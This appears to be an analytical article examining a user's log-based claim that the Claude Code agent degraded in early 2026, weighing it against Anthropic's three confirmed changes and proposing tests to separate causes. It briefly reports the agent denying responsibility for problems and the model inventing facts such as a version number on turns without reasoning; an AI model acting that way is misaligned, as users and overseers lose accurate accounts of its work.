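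All three can change without the agent getting worse. In March, 26% of the model requests came from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent edits it, the read and the edit can end up in different logs, and Vanik doesn't say whether the analysis combined those logs. The number of interrupts also depends on how closely someone is watching the agent. After 8 March, Vanik stopped running many sessions at once and went back to supervising one at a time, which gave him more chances to interrupt.

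Vanik also wrote a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs when the agent is about to end its turn. The script searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known limitation" and makes the agent carry on if it finds one. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that. TechRadar repeated this rise from zero, but Vanik added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script may not have existed before 8 March. The analysis lists six earlier occasions when the user had to correct the agent for denying responsibility for a problem, so the behaviour wasn't entirely new. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have allowed a fair comparison of the two periods.

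The script doesn't check whether a phrase is justified, so it counts a violation even when an agent correctly reports that a test was failing "before my changes". *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post that weighs both sides of the dispute, says the script had zero false positives, but Vanik's report contains no audit to support this.

Some of the report's numbers are inconsistent. It counts 173 violations, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its breakdown by day to 176. It also marks the wrong week as the lowest for reads per edit. The 642% rise in the word "simplest" in the user's prompts is based on about 4 uses before 8 March and 19 after. These problems don't affect the three main measures, but a model's claims about logs need checking as much as its claims about code.

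### The dispute over hidden thinking

The report's explanation is that Claude had begun to think less before acting. Each block of thinking in the logs has a signature. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the text, so Vanik used it to estimate the length of hidden blocks. The median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 late in the month. From 5 March, Claude Code hid the text of more and more blocks, and by 12 March it was hiding the text of all of them. According to the report, this kept users from seeing how little the model was thinking.

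Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, replied that hiding the text changed only the display, not how much the model thought. He added that locally saved logs also lack the hidden text, so they could mislead a model that analyses them.

Vanik's estimates support Cherny on this point, because the estimated length of thinking didn't fall when the text was hidden. The median estimate was about 560 characters on 1–5 March, when almost all the text was still visible, and about 600 after 12 March, when none was.

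But Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced thinking. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think at each turn. In early March, Claude Code lowered its default *effort* from high to medium, a setting that trades more thinking against speed and cost. Only the first change came early enough to explain a fall in February.

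Later, Cherny read five transcripts from another dissatisfied user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. The model had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of packages, on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Turns without reasoning should be rare at high effort, since AWS, which also offers Claude, says in its documentation that the model will "almost always think" at that setting.

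Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning were correct, so nobody can tell how much the missing reasoning mattered. He suggested turning off adaptive thinking. The user who had sent the transcripts did so and soon reported similar mistakes. *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions another user who saw no invented facts in the 20 hours after making the same change.

Vanik's median would probably not reveal this problem. A turn without thinking has no thinking block to measure, so the median length can stay the same while such turns become more common.

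### The three changes that Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* doesn't mention adaptive thinking. It attributes the complaints to three other changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Shorter waits, because the interface sometimes seemed frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
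| Older reasoning deleted when a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March–10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption of old sessions | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, with exceptions for complex tasks | 16–20 April | Less wordy output from Opus 4.7 | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

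Anthropic's evaluations of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff but restored the higher setting after users objected.

The second change introduced an ordinary software bug that got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug made every later request keep only the latest block of reasoning. The agent kept working but could no longer see why it had made earlier edits, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

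The bug was hard to find because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

A test for this bug would have to simulate an idle hour, send at least two more messages, and check the stored reasoning after each. A test that stopped after the first message would pass, because deleting the old reasoning once was the intended behaviour.

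The third change passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each did. One evaluation then showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and user complaints didn't point clearly to any one of them. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response.

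### Re-running the reviewer

Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the repositories needed to understand the code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Anthropic is adding support for extra repositories to the reviewer.

The test covered a single bug, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic doesn't say how often it ran each model, how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised, or whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories. The result shows that a stronger model with full context can find such a bug, but not how much the context contributed. It also doesn't show that Anthropic could easily have prevented the bug, because the company released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the faulty change.

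### Why the two accounts don't match

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the logs "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The dates don't support this, because the logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the brevity instruction, and only their last week overlaps with the deletion bug. Of the three changes, only the lower default effort could have affected most of March.

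But most of the fall in reads per edit came earlier:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

About four-fifths of the ratio's fall from 6.6 to 2.0 had happened by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic's first confirmed change. The rise in interrupts fits Anthropic's dates better because it came mainly after 8 March, but Vanik also began supervising the agent more closely then.

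The new model and adaptive thinking fit the timing of the February decline better, since both arrived by 9 February. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took Anthropic's account to mean that the models themselves were not the cause. That may be right for the three confirmed problems, but whether the new model contributed to the February decline is unsettled, because Vanik's tables don't separate sessions by model.

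Matching dates would be weak evidence anyway, because changes were frequent. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists new versions of Claude Code on both 17 and 18 April. According to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*, Claude's daily users almost tripled between January and early March, which could have strained Anthropic's computing capacity.

### A small baseline and a growing workload

In the first period, 72 of the agent's edits, or 6.2%, were to files it hadn't recently read. So it made about 1,160 edits in total, compared with almost 15,000 in the third period. The first period accounts for roughly 7% of the tool calls in the analysis.

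Chance is still an unlikely explanation. Even if similarities between edits in the same session made the 1,160 edits equivalent to only 58 independent ones, the upper end of the 95% interval would be about 16%, well below the 24.2% in the second period.

The bigger problem is that the two-week baseline may not represent normal work. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 during the baseline, when nothing was supposed to be wrong. The 21.8 comes from just three days of logs, which shows how much the ratio can vary with the task. A longer baseline would have helped, but Vanik says Claude had deleted his January logs.

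The work also changed, although PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo describing "a very consistent, high complexity work environment". Vanik's report describes one to three sessions at a time on two parts of IREE in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. A quarter of March's requests came from Bureau, a system for running many agents together.

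An agent has less existing code to read in a new project, so this shift could have lowered reads per edit by itself. It could also explain why the share of changes that wrote a whole file rose from 4.9% to 10.0%, since Claude Code uses the same tool to create new files and to rewrite existing ones. The report presents the increase as careless rewriting of existing files.

The report's most dramatic figure is an 80-fold rise in model requests, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the user typed about as many prompts as before. The February count is probably too low, because the percentages for the first period imply about 16,000 tool calls, more than ten for every request the report lists for January and February combined. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied had only about 1.2 tool calls per request.

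Some tool calls may also have been counted twice. *Between the Commits* (2026) found that raw Claude Code logs often repeat earlier events after a compaction, so an analyst has to remove duplicates by event ID. Vanik's report mentions removing duplicate requests but not duplicate tool calls. Duplicates inflate totals more than ratios, so the fall in reads per edit is more trustworthy than the 80-fold rise.

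### What would have separated the causes

The logs are good evidence that the agent's recorded behaviour in these projects changed sharply between early February and March. They don't show that its patches got worse, because Vanik didn't measure test failures, reverts or later bug fixes. They also don't show whether other users saw the same change or what caused it.

Each possible cause predicts a different pattern:

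| Possible cause | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A change between sessions on the old model and the new one | The model name in each session's log |
| Too little adaptive thinking | More mistakes on turns without a thinking block | A sample of turns with and without one, checked by people |
| Lower default effort | A change on 4 March, only in sessions that used the default | The effort setting of each request, which Anthropic's telemetry records |
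| Deleted reasoning | Trouble only after an idle hour, from 26 March | Timestamps in the logs |
| Different work | Little change within one project and type of task | The same measures for each project separately |
| Closer supervision | More interrupts, with no change in reads per edit | The number of sessions open at once |

Vanik could have run most of these tests on the logs he had. He would have needed an experiment to separate the effects of changes that arrived together, such as Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking. He could have rerun a fixed set of old tasks from the same base commits, randomly setting adaptive thinking to on or off and effort to high or medium, since users could control both. Because the tasks were fixed, repeating them every week would also have shown whether the agent had changed.

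Only Anthropic could find out how far the decline extended beyond this group. Its study of about 400,000 sessions covers these months and includes success rates, so Anthropic could break those rates down by week, model and effort setting. Anthropic has also promised to gradually roll out changes that might make the agent less capable. If it chooses at random who gets each change first, the remaining users will be a comparison group.

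Users will have less information because newer Claude models omit the thinking text by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vanik asked Anthropic to report how many tokens the model uses for thinking in each response, which would let users track the amount of thinking without seeing its content.
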